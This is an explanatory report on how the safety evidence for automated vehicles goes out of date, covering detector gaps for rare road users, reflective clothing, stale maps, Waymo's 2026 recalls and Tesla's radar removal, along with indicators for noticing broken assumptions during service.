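Argoverse 2, a collection of driving recordings, has labels for 26 classes of object. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a new lidar detector with older ones, including the widely used CenterPoint.

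| Class | CenterPoint | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 46.5 | 75.9 |
| Bicyclist | 20.1 | 51.3 |
| Stroller | 0.5 | 39.5 |
| Wheeled device, such as an e-scooter | 10.9 | 40.1 |
| Rider of a wheeled device | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Wheelchair | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Construction cone | 29.5 | 60.9 |
| Message-board trailer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer detectors are better at almost everything, but they still label wheelchair users correctly far less often than pedestrians. As in the bus tests, the overall score can be misleading. Of two other detectors in the comparison, SAFDNet scored higher than FSDv2 overall (39.7 against 37.6) but much lower for wheelchairs (1.4 against 17.1).

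Poor detection may not be due only to a lack of training examples. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports poor detection of e-scooters, strollers and wheelchairs despite a significant amount of training data. Small objects are also hard to detect because they reflect few laser beams. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that even people struggle to find a stroller in lidar data.

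### What a detector calls an unfamiliar object

A detector that meets something outside its classes, like the kangaroo in the earlier example, may label it as something else or treat it as part of the background. The second error is worse because no detection then prompts the vehicle to brake. The 26 classes of Argoverse 2 do not include delivery robots or cargo bikes, so its scores don't measure whether a detector notices either.

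Ma and colleagues studied which wrong labels detectors assign. They retrained detectors on all 18 classes in nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, including classes with fewer than 5,000 examples. The detectors most often confused rare objects with the most common class of the same general kind, labelling unusual vehicles as cars, and children and police officers as adults. Many of these mistakes are fairly harmless, since a vehicle should stop for a child and an adult alike. These detectors were trained on some examples of each class, so the results for an entirely new class would presumably be no better.

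In this test, CenterPoint scored about 77 on common classes and about 4 on rare ones. Ma and colleagues then combined its results with correct, hand-labelled boxes in the camera images, and the score for rare classes rose to 73.6. The lidar detector had therefore located most of the rare objects, and its main problem was recognising them.

Hand-labelled boxes are not available on the road, but a camera detector can partly replace them. With the best camera detector Ma and colleagues tried, the score for rare classes was 29.2, compared with 9.2 for CCF, a 2026 detector that learns from camera and lidar data together. They attribute the advantage largely to broader training data. Flat boxes in photographs are much cheaper to draw than three-dimensional ones, so camera detectors can learn from larger and more varied collections. This is good evidence that broad training reduces the problem,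 although 29.2 is still far below the score for common classes.

A vehicle can also avoid an object without knowing what it is. Ma and colleagues trained their detectors to give each object several labels at once, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". They ignored the broader labels during testing, so their scores do not measure how many unfamiliar objects the label "object" would have caught. That label could plausibly help a vehicle detect a delivery robot. The drawback is false alarms, because sparse lidar data often make it hard to tell an object from the background. A shuttle that kept braking for shrubs would be of little use, and Gilroy and colleagues point out that unnecessary emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions.

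### How a road user moves

Many older datasets label both pedestrians and e-scooter riders as "person", so a test on such a dataset does not penalize a detector that mistakes a rider for a pedestrian. The mistake can matter on the road because, as Rasch and Pai note, an e-scooter rider may look like a pedestrian from afar but travel as fast as a cyclist.

In braking tests, the shuttle needs about 2.6 seconds to stop from 30 km/h. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 3.6 m in that time, and a scooter rider at 20 km/h covers about 14 m. If the planner assumes that riders move at walking pace, it may ignore a rider 10 m to the side who will reach the shuttle's path before the shuttle can stop.

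The planner can measure speed from successive frames instead of relying on the label. But when a rider comes out from behind a van, the planner has only a few frames to work with. The label can also affect the planner's prediction of what the person will do next. Scooter riders take different routes and have different braking distances from cyclists and pedestrians, and they are often less predictable than cyclists. The shuttle's image tests (E1) cover none of this. The simulation (E4) could, but only if it includes scooter riders who behave realistically.

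### Reflective clothing

An ordinary pedestrian can become hard to detect just by changing clothes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (research for IIHS, January 2025), Kidd and Spivey drove three cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.

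The table shows the average reduction in speed with low beams and the brightest street lighting, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

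The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy when it wore the strips, at any level of lighting. Both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black under the same lamps, so the strips must have caused the failure. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the cars that failed had radar. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run, which shows that the problem can be solved.

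Some of these results would have been very hard to predict. The Honda slowed by 95% under moderate lighting when the dummy wore white clothing, but by only 62% under brighter lighting. It had also earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the standard IIHS night test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly.

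Real road workers usually wear fluorescent clothing with reflective material, and Kidd and Spivey did not establish whether that causes the same trouble. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the US motoring association, tested four newer cars using a dummy in such clothing, with five runs per car in each condition. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes.

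The totals combine cars with very different results. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothes instead of ordinary ones, a Chevrolet went from one successful run to three and a Tesla from four to five, while a Toyota succeeded in all five both times. A Honda Accord went from two to none. It had reacted to the dummy in three of five runs with ordinary clothes, but with high-visibility clothes it neither warned nor braked in any run. If the clothing made no difference, all three reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about one time in twelve. That is weak evidence on its own, but the CR-V's failures make chance a less likely explanation.

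By day, the high-visibility clothing did no harm in any of the four cars. The shuttle runs only in daylight, so these failures would matter for it mainly if the operator extended the service into the evening. They also occurred in driver-assistance systems, and an automated vehicle with lidar may do better. Even so, a company could easily leave reflective clothing out of its test images because it assumes the clothing can only help.

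### Signs and roadworks

Roadworks bring several changes at once. Workers in reflective clothing stand among cones and temporary signs, and traffic no longer follows the painted lanes. Liu and colleagues' lidar detector scored 60.9 for cones and 77.9 for construction barrels, the latter about the same as for pedestrians. It scored zero for message-board trailers, the mobile signs that warn of a closed lane. A trailer is large enough to reflect plenty of laser light, so the system may well detect it but classify it as something else. The vehicle would then probably avoid hitting the trailer, but it would still need a camera to read the warning.

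A new permanent sign can require many new tests, including tests on signs that have not changed. In *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles*, Madala and Do imagine software that recognises when a vehicle is driving the wrong way down a road. It uses the results of two other networks, one for traffic signs and one for road markings. When engineers retrain the first network to recognise a new sign, they have to check that it still recognises the old ones and that the wrong-way software still works. New road markings could affect the same software through the second network. The example includes no measurements.

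### Maps that no longer match the street

Many automated vehicles carry a detailed map of lanes, crossings and signs. If the town moves a crossing by 30 m, the map is wrong, but the detector may still recognise the crossing perfectly because it looks like any other. Retraining the detector would not help, because the error is in the map.

In 2021 Lambert and Hays published *Trust, but Verify*, the first dataset for detecting mismatches between maps and streets. They searched thousands of hours of recordings from a test fleet in six North American cities but found too few real changes to train on. They therefore altered maps by computer, for instance by deleting a crossing, and trained networks to detect the mismatches. The networks could then recognise real changes too. However, a programmer chose the artificial changes, so training may not cover an unusual junction layout or a temporary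 diversion.

Even a perfect check of this kind detects a change only when a vehicle reaches it. The first shuttle to reach the moved crossing would still have the old map, and it would have to handle the crossing safely before anyone could warn the others. On a short loop with several shuttles, the change might be found within one lap, but in a large city, months could pass before a vehicle visits a rebuilt side street.

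### From one place to another

Moving a vehicle to another town or country changes nearly everything around it at once. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Wang and colleagues found that detectors lost a great deal of accuracy when moved between datasets from different countries, mainly because the cars differed in size. The detectors had learned the typical size of a car in one country and drew boxes of that size in the other.

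Suppose a detector draws a box 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, centred on a car measuring 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.7 m. The box fills only 57% of the car's volume. Benchmarks commonly require 70% overlap for cars, so this car counts as missed even though the detector found it. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with a simple correction based on the average size of cars in the new country. The error still matters for safety, because the car extends 45 cm beyond the box at each end, but it is much less serious than failing to see the car.

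Other local differences are harder to remedy. Madala and Do ran a standard detector on 50 images from nuScenes and 50 from a dataset recorded in New York and around San Francisco. In one nuScenes image, the detector missed pedestrians on a dimly lit, sheltered pavement, and Madala and Do found no similar pavement in the 50 images from the other dataset. A single image is very weak evidence, and they acknowledge that they analysed few, but it illustrates how test data from one city can lack a feature of another.

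They propose giving each region its own model. If a model fails in snow in Minnesota, engineers could correct and retest only that model, while vehicles in Phoenix carry on as before. This would save a lot of retesting, but each regional model might learn from fewer examples, and the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that broad training data matter most for rare road users. A company could perhaps get both benefits by training one model on data from everywhere and adjusting it for each region, but it would still have to test every adjusted version.

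### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The shuttle company also needs to know how fast conditions are changing on its six kilometres of road, and general figures are little help. Gilroy and colleagues cite a market forecast that shared e-scooters may eventually account for 8–15% of trips under five miles, but that figure is worldwide. The Gothenburg images contain slightly more e-scooter riders than cyclists, but Rasch and Pai selected images to balance the classes, so the numbers do not reflect actual traffic. Cameras can provide a local count. In 2018, the city of Santa Monica worked with university researchers on a system that detected and counted e-scooters ridden on pavements.

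The faster scooter use grows, the sooner the shuttle's detector may exceed its allowed miss rate. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 5% of scooter riders, and the safety case allows it to miss 1.2% of the two groups combined. The detector stays within this limit until scooter riders make up 5% of the combined group. If their share is 2% today and grows by a quarter each year, it will reach 5% in about four years. If it doubles each year, it will reach 5% in about 16 months. A combined limit also hides that each scooter rider is five times as likely to be missed as a pedestrian, so a separate limit for riders would be safer.

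Any one sign or crossing may stay the same for years, which is why Lambert and Hays had to search so many recordings, but a whole route can change often. If the shuttle's loop has 40 signs, crossings and junctions and each changes once in ten years on average, the loop changes about four times a year. An annual review of the map would then nearly always come too late for at least one change.

Test results can also become too pessimistic as manufacturers improve their vehicles. In 2019 AAA tested earlier versions of its four cars at night, and none avoided the dummy in any of 16 runs. In 2025 the newer versions avoided it in 12 of 20. Applying the 2025 result to an older car would overestimate its performance.

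## Case reports from deployed vehicles

Unlike in a test, nobody chooses the conditions that a fleet meets in service. The fullest public record of such a fleet covers Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi market. In 2026 Waymo put a new set of sensors into driverless service and filed four safety recalls. The recall filings give dates and counts of events, but Waymo publishes much less about the tests behind its decisions.

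### Waymo's sixth set of sensors

By February 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo (2026) describes its sixth-generation system, which was then about to start driverless service, as the product of that experience. But vehicles with earlier sensors had driven almost all of those miles, because the new system had driven only with a person at the wheel.

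Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo also fitted a new 17-megapixel camera chip, redesigned how the lidar illuminates a scene, and wrote new radar algorithms. The system goes into different vehicles, the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, so the sensors sit in new positions. Waymo wants to use it in extreme winter weather.

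Several of these changes resemble ones that lowered the detector's scores in the cross-sensor experiments, where researchers deliberately left the detector unchanged. Waymo writes that it adapts its software to each vehicle, so the experiments are a reason to ask for new tests but don't show that the new vehicles detect objects any worse.

Waymo (2024) lists closed-course, simulation and public-road testing for the new system. Driverless operation began about 18 months after Waymo unveiled the system. In its 2026 announcement, Waymo says it validated the system through its safety framework, but gives no results, pass marks or list of the earlier evidence it kept.

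Waymo must have carried something over from earlier generations, because Automotive Dive reported at the unveiling that knowledge from them shortens training and validation, and could halve the time needed to remove the safety drivers. How reasonable this shorter schedule is depends on what Waymo kept. After a change of sensors, for example, it can still use a list of dangerous situations to simulate, but not measurements made with the old sensors.

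Waymo opened the rollout to employees and their guests first, with the public to follow. Employees are probably quicker than customers to report odd behaviour, and fewer vehicles are on the road at that stage. Staging the rollout this way protects pedestrians and other drivers less, because they encounter the vehicles no matter who is riding in them.

Three months later, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles across both generations, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A Waymo vehicle without passengers had driven onto a flooded road in San Antonio and been swept away. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, the defect was that a vehicle that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a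 faster road might slow down but not stop.

On that description, the sensors had worked correctly and the fault lay in the decision that followed. Both generations seem to have shared this fault. When software is carried over to a new set of sensors, greater similarity between the old and new systems makes past experience more useful, but it also makes old faults more likely to persist.

### Closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026

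Most of Waymo's early driverless experience came from city streets. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that its driverless cars began using Phoenix freeways in 2024, initially with employees aboard. Customers there could not book freeway rides until the end of 2025, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

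Problems with roadworks appeared within months. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved its vehicles' awareness of and response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

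Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Nobody reported a collision.

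Five of the 13 events happened on one day and seven on another, so several vehicles probably made the same mistake in much the same situation, and the events should not be counted as independent failures. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't, but every vehicle with the same software may misread it until someone intervenes.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation and able to use freeways without a driver. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and let remote staff help more.

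Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning vehicles to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Passengers could ride on freeways again on 29 July, first in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. Company officials said that the vehicles had gone through software upgrades, simulation and testing in the meantime. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo mentioned "advanced scene recognition" and routing. Waymo told Engadget that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and informed regulators, and that it had identified "an area of improvement".

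None of these accounts includes test results, which would have been useful because part of the remedy was a change of priorities, and that can cause new problems. For example, if a car used to swerve through a gap in the cones to avoid a slow truck and now stays in its lane, engineers have to check that it brakes for the truck in time. A test of whether it keeps out of construction zones would not cover that.

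### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 more times in the autumn, after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the recall documents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, stressed that the incidents it examined had also happened after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

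Another correction may have failed in between. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and that three vehicles drove into lanes closed with cones a few days later. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), however, the DMV dates an entry by three vehicles near Burlingame to 5 November, the day before the update. These could be two events or one event with two reported dates. Only the later date would be evidence against the update.

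The autumn events show that the June remedy was not sufficient, and that whatever tests preceded the return to freeways had missed some of the situations that mattered. The filings are not enough to tell how much the remedy helped. The spring filing lists 13 events in 38 days and the autumn one 11 in 40 days, but the recalled fleet had grown by 16%, and Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its vehicles drove or how many closures they passed in either period. The autumn recall also concerns closed lanes in general, a wider category than construction zones. The remedy could therefore have prevented most entries and still left 11.

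One incident fell outside the stated scope of the remedy. On 6 November, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder of a freeway in San Francisco to try to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. As far as the published accounts show, there was no construction zone.

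On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy. Before the DMV lets the vehicles back on freeways, it wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

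The November recall, unlike the June one, includes sixth-generation vehicles. Wilkins takes the filing to mean that both generations were involved in the events. If so, the new sensors did not solve the problem, which again suggests that the problem is mainly in software the two generations share.

Waymo called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and emphasised that nobody had been hurt and no vehicle had hit anything. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with seven vehicles making the same error on one day in May.

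### Police hand signals and school buses

Waymo's other November recall, also of 4,488 vehicles, followed a collision on 8 May, before the June remedy existed. An officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the filing, passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward into a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

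The car recognized the officer's signal and stopped, so a test with the officer in full view throughout would not have revealed this fault. Testers would have had to hide the officer after the car stopped and check whether the car stayed there. Human drivers assume an instruction still applies when a truck blocks their view of the person who gave it, which may be why nobody thought to test for this.

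Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said the update was meant to improve how its vehicles respond to manual commands from police and other emergency workers. It has not published the tests of the update. The whole fleet has had the update only since November, so a lack of further reports would still be weak evidence that it works.

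In the recall for passing school buses, the vehicles also responded correctly at first but then did not wait long enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop sign.

Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and claimed that it now performed better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations under inquiry happened after Waymo had reported the remedy as deployed.

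### Dark traffic lights and a delivery robot

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across much of the city, and many Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked streets. Waymo later said that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote employee a request for confirmation before crossing. By the company's count, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

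A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the newest request will wait another 15 minutes for an answer. Each stopped vehicle also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis.

Ordinary drills, like those of the invented shuttle (E7), would not have predicted this, because a power cut causes all the problems at once. Waymo announced an update that would tell its vehicles about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces requests to remote staff, but the company has published no test of how those staff would cope with the next large surge.

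The collision with a delivery robot was much less serious. In December 2024, a Waymo turning right in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics robot at low speed. Delivery robots are a fairly new kind of road user, but Waymo said that its system had correctly identified this one as an inanimate object.

If that is right, labelling the robot an object may have been part of the problem. A car can reasonably pass closer to a traffic cone than to a pedestrian, because the cone will not move and cannot be hurt. A delivery robot is inanimate but moves like a pedestrian. The detector would have passed a test that only checked whether it found the robot and labelled it an object. Waymo has not published a comparison of its vehicles' behaviour around such robots before and after the collision.

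### Tesla without radar

From late April 2021, Tesla built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without forward radar. This older case concerns driver assistance rather than driverless cars, but it is a useful contrast because outside organisations held part of the evidence and could withdraw it. They had based their ratings of both models on cars with forward radar as well as cameras.

Tesla announced this change in May, so nobody had to detect it. NHTSA then removed its marks of approval from cars built on or after 27 April for four features: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, automatic braking in an imminent crash, and extra braking force when the driver brakes too weakly. Consumer Reports withdrew the Model 3's "Top Pick" label, and IIHS withdrew its highest safety award. IIHS restored its award about a month later, after testing the new version, and Consumer Reports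 also restored its label.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that all four features were still active and that NHTSA removes the marks automatically until it has retested new hardware. As a precaution, Tesla had temporarily lowered the top speed for automatic steering, increased the minimum following distance and warned that some features might be switched off at delivery.

Suspending every rating until someone retests the car is a blunt rule. Lane departure warning uses a camera to find painted lines, so losing the radar did not obviously affect it, yet NHTSA removed that mark with the others. The advantage is that nobody has to predict which features depend on the missing part.

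The new tests checked only whether the car warned and braked for a target on a track, not how often it braked without cause in ordinary traffic. In early 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after several hundred complaints about unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The complaints do not prove that the missing radar was the cause, but a restored rating for automatic braking could not have ruled it out.

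### Which kind of failure each case was

Outsiders can only tentatively sort these cases into changed surroundings, changed vehicles, extended services and gaps from the start.

| Case | Most plausible classification | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's sixth set of sensors | Changed vehicle, with service extended to severe winter weather | Which earlier results Waymo kept and which it produced again |
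| Flooded roads | Gap from the start | Whether Waymo had tested impassable water on fast roads |
| Closed freeway lanes | Extended service with a gap in its evidence | What the evidence for freeway service assumed about closures |
| Police hand signals | Gap from the start | Whether any earlier test hid the officer |
| School buses | Gap from the start | Whether an earlier version of the software waited correctly |
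| San Francisco power cut | Gap from the start, made worse by a growing fleet | The highest rate of requests for which Waymo had planned |
| Delivery robot | Changed surroundings | How the software predicted the robot's movement |
| Tesla's radar | Changed vehicle | Tesla's own tests before it removed the radar |

The freeway case is the hardest to classify. The trouble began soon after Waymo opened freeways to customers, which suggests that the relevant change was the extension of the service. Each roadworks site is also a change in the surroundings. But roadworks are normal on freeways, and the Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them existed before the vehicles arrived. A safety case for freeway service that did not cover roadworks would have been incomplete from the start. Waymo may have covered them but relied on tests that turned out to be too easy.

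A software update could have introduced the fault in both the school-bus and hand-signal cases, which would make them cases of a changed vehicle. Waymo regularly updates its vehicles' software, so it can rarely claim that nothing has changed. To find out whether an update was responsible, an outsider would need to run old versions of the software on the same situations.

The table lists no cases involving worn or ageing sensors. Waymo's maintenance may be good, or wear may cause few failures in vehicles only a few years old. It may also be impossible to recognise such cases from outside. If a scratched lens contributed to a missed pedestrian, an incident report would probably describe only the missed pedestrian.

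### What recalls leave out

US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. A recall therefore happens only if someone notices the problem and the company, or eventually the regulator, judges it serious enough. A company that looks harder for faults and reports them more readily will have more recalls than a careless one. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counts six Waymo recalls by June 2026, but that number is a poor measure of how safe the vehicles are.

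Outsiders first brought some of the problems to public attention. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation after a media report about one vehicle, and the Austin school district then supplied a much longer list of incidents. Footage from a passenger in May and footage of the police cars in November circulated on social media. Waymo may already have known about these events from its own data. But a similar error on a quiet street at night may leave no video, collision or complaint, which makes it easy to miss, and it may never reach the public record.

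The date of a recall can also be misleading. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 for hitting chains, gates and similar barriers, months after every affected vehicle had received the new software. The hand-signal recall came six months after the crash that led to it. Using filing dates to work out when the fleet got worse would put the change off by half a year or more.

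The number of recalled vehicles shows how many ran the affected software, not how many dangerous events occurred. In June, Waymo reported that 100% of the 3,871 affected vehicles had the defect because they all ran the same software, but it listed only 13 events. Such a recall need not take vehicles off the road, because Waymo delivers the new software remotely or restricts where the vehicles may drive until it is ready.

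The largest omission is the safety case itself, because neither Waymo nor Tesla has published a complete one for the vehicles described here, although Waymo publishes descriptions of its methods. A filing can show that cars drove past a closed ramp, but it does not identify the claim this disproved, the test that had supported that claim, or the other claims that relied on the same test. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo corrected one item of evidence in June or reviewed everything that depended on it.

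### Crash rates beside the incidents

Waymo answers criticism of individual incidents by pointing to its crash record. In November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. In June it had claimed 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, and such results depend on which human drivers and roads are used.

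Independent figures support this. IIHS found that driverless vehicles had a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers in Phoenix, though its researchers cautioned that crashes are reported under different rules for the two groups. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company also put many more cars on the road there during that period.

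A fleet can repeatedly enter construction zones and still have a good crash record. None of the 24 reported freeway events in 2026 led to a collision, so none raised the crash rate. When Waymo announced the June recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving its vehicles on or near freeways in the Phoenix area, and none involved a construction zone. Someone monitoring only those data would not have known about the problem.

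An overall crash rate can also hide a problem that does cause crashes. Suppose that 5% of a fleet's miles are on freeways, and that its injury crash rate there starts out the same as elsewhere and then doubles. The overall rate rises by only 5%. If it was 82% below the rate for human drivers, it is now about 81% below, a difference few people would notice.

The crash record is still strong evidence of how often the fleet as a whole has crashed on the roads it has used, and two dozen entries into closed lanes do not show that Waymo's vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers. But road workers behind a row of cones depend on the vehicles staying out of closed lanes, and an average over nearly 200 million mostly urban miles is weak evidence that they do. How far the same miles can support claims about the sixth-generation vehicles is a separate, statistical question.

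## Noticing in operation that an assumption no longer holds

A company that waits for crashes may be late to notice problems like Waymo's entries into closed lanes, or may never notice them. To notice them sooner, it has to pick assumptions from its safety case, measure them while the vehicles drive, and decide in advance which values should cause concern.

### Turning an assumption into a number

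UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to notice when an assumption no longer holds in operation. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, stress that a measurement is an SPI only if it has a threshold and is tied to a claim. A company may know that one camera misses 1% of pedestrians, but that figure becomes an SPI only when someone works out how many misses the vehicle can tolerate given its other sensors. How smoothly a car corners is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

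The invented shuttle's image tests (E1) and traffic count (E6) rest on an assumed mix of road users. In the earlier example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 5% of scooter riders, so its overall miss rate reaches the 1.2% limit when riders make up 5% of the two groups combined. The company could count both groups with the shuttle's cameras every week and set an alarm at 4%. The alarm would come a year before the limit is reached if the riders' share grows by a quarter each year, or about four months before if it doubles each year.

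This count is meant to guard against the detector's limits, but it relies on the same detector. One of the first e-scooter detectors recognised only about 75% of riders. If the shuttle's detector also missed a quarter of riders and labelled them as pedestrians, a true share of 5% would appear as 3.75% and would not trigger an alarm. Someone should therefore periodically count riders by hand in a sample of recordings.

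The lidar measurements (E2) apply to the fleet only if every lidar in it performs like the one on the test bench. To check this assumption, the company can track the share of pedestrians detected by the cameras within 15 m that the lidar misses, and set a threshold for that share.

Weather and light are easier to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) turns the ODD of a self-parking car into numerical limits. For instance, rain counts as heavy from 7.7 mm an hour, and the densest of five grades of fog means visibility below 60 m. The car uses its current readings to calculate how much confidence to place in its object detector.

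Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to learn refined limits from simulated drives. One learned rule appears to be the wrong way round. If "fog" means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rule accepts fast driving in very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but rejects it when visibility is better. An engineer should therefore check learned limits before attaching them to a claim.

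### What a breach means for a claim

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a breach of an SPI means that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach. For example, scooter riders could stay at 2% of the shuttle's road users while a new type of scooter triples the rate at which the detector misses them. The combined miss rate would then be 1.28%, above the limit, but the SPI for the riders' share would not change.

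The threshold also has to match the claim. The claim that the detector misses no more than 1.2% is still true when riders reach 4%, so the company would have to attach this SPI to the narrower claim that riders make up less than 4%. A breach makes the narrower claim false, so it no longer supports the claims above it, though those may still be true.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) connects a monitor's result to a claim about crashes. It multiplies a misperception rate of 23% by the frequency of the situation under study, about 0.22% of camera frames, and cautiously assumes that every such misperception causes a crash. This gives a crash rate of about 0.05% per frame, and a safety expert then reviews the difference between that rate and the permitted one.

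A single rare event may not mean that its assumed rate has been exceeded. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet that has driven 20 million km at exactly that rate has an 18% chance of having had at least one incident, so a single incident is weak evidence that the budget has been exceeded. The chance of two or more is under 2%. Only someone with the whole fleet's records can tell whether there has been one incident or several.

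A large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. The first detects losses that occur without a breach of a lower-level SPI, the second detects new breaches of an SPI before analysts have finished examining earlier ones, and the third detects breaches that recur after the company has responded. An SPI for entries into closed lanes, combined with the third meta-SPI, would have shown in the autumn that Waymo's June remedy was insufficient. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal on a fleet.

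### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is linked to operational data so that engineers re-evaluate and revise it during service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea with an aviation example, a set of principles and a life cycle. The idea conflicts with an older view, summarised in the *Dynamic Assurance Cases* slides (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument was invalid to begin with if experience in service forces a change to it. That view seems fair when the argument had a gap, such as the missing wheelchairs, but not when the surroundings have changed.

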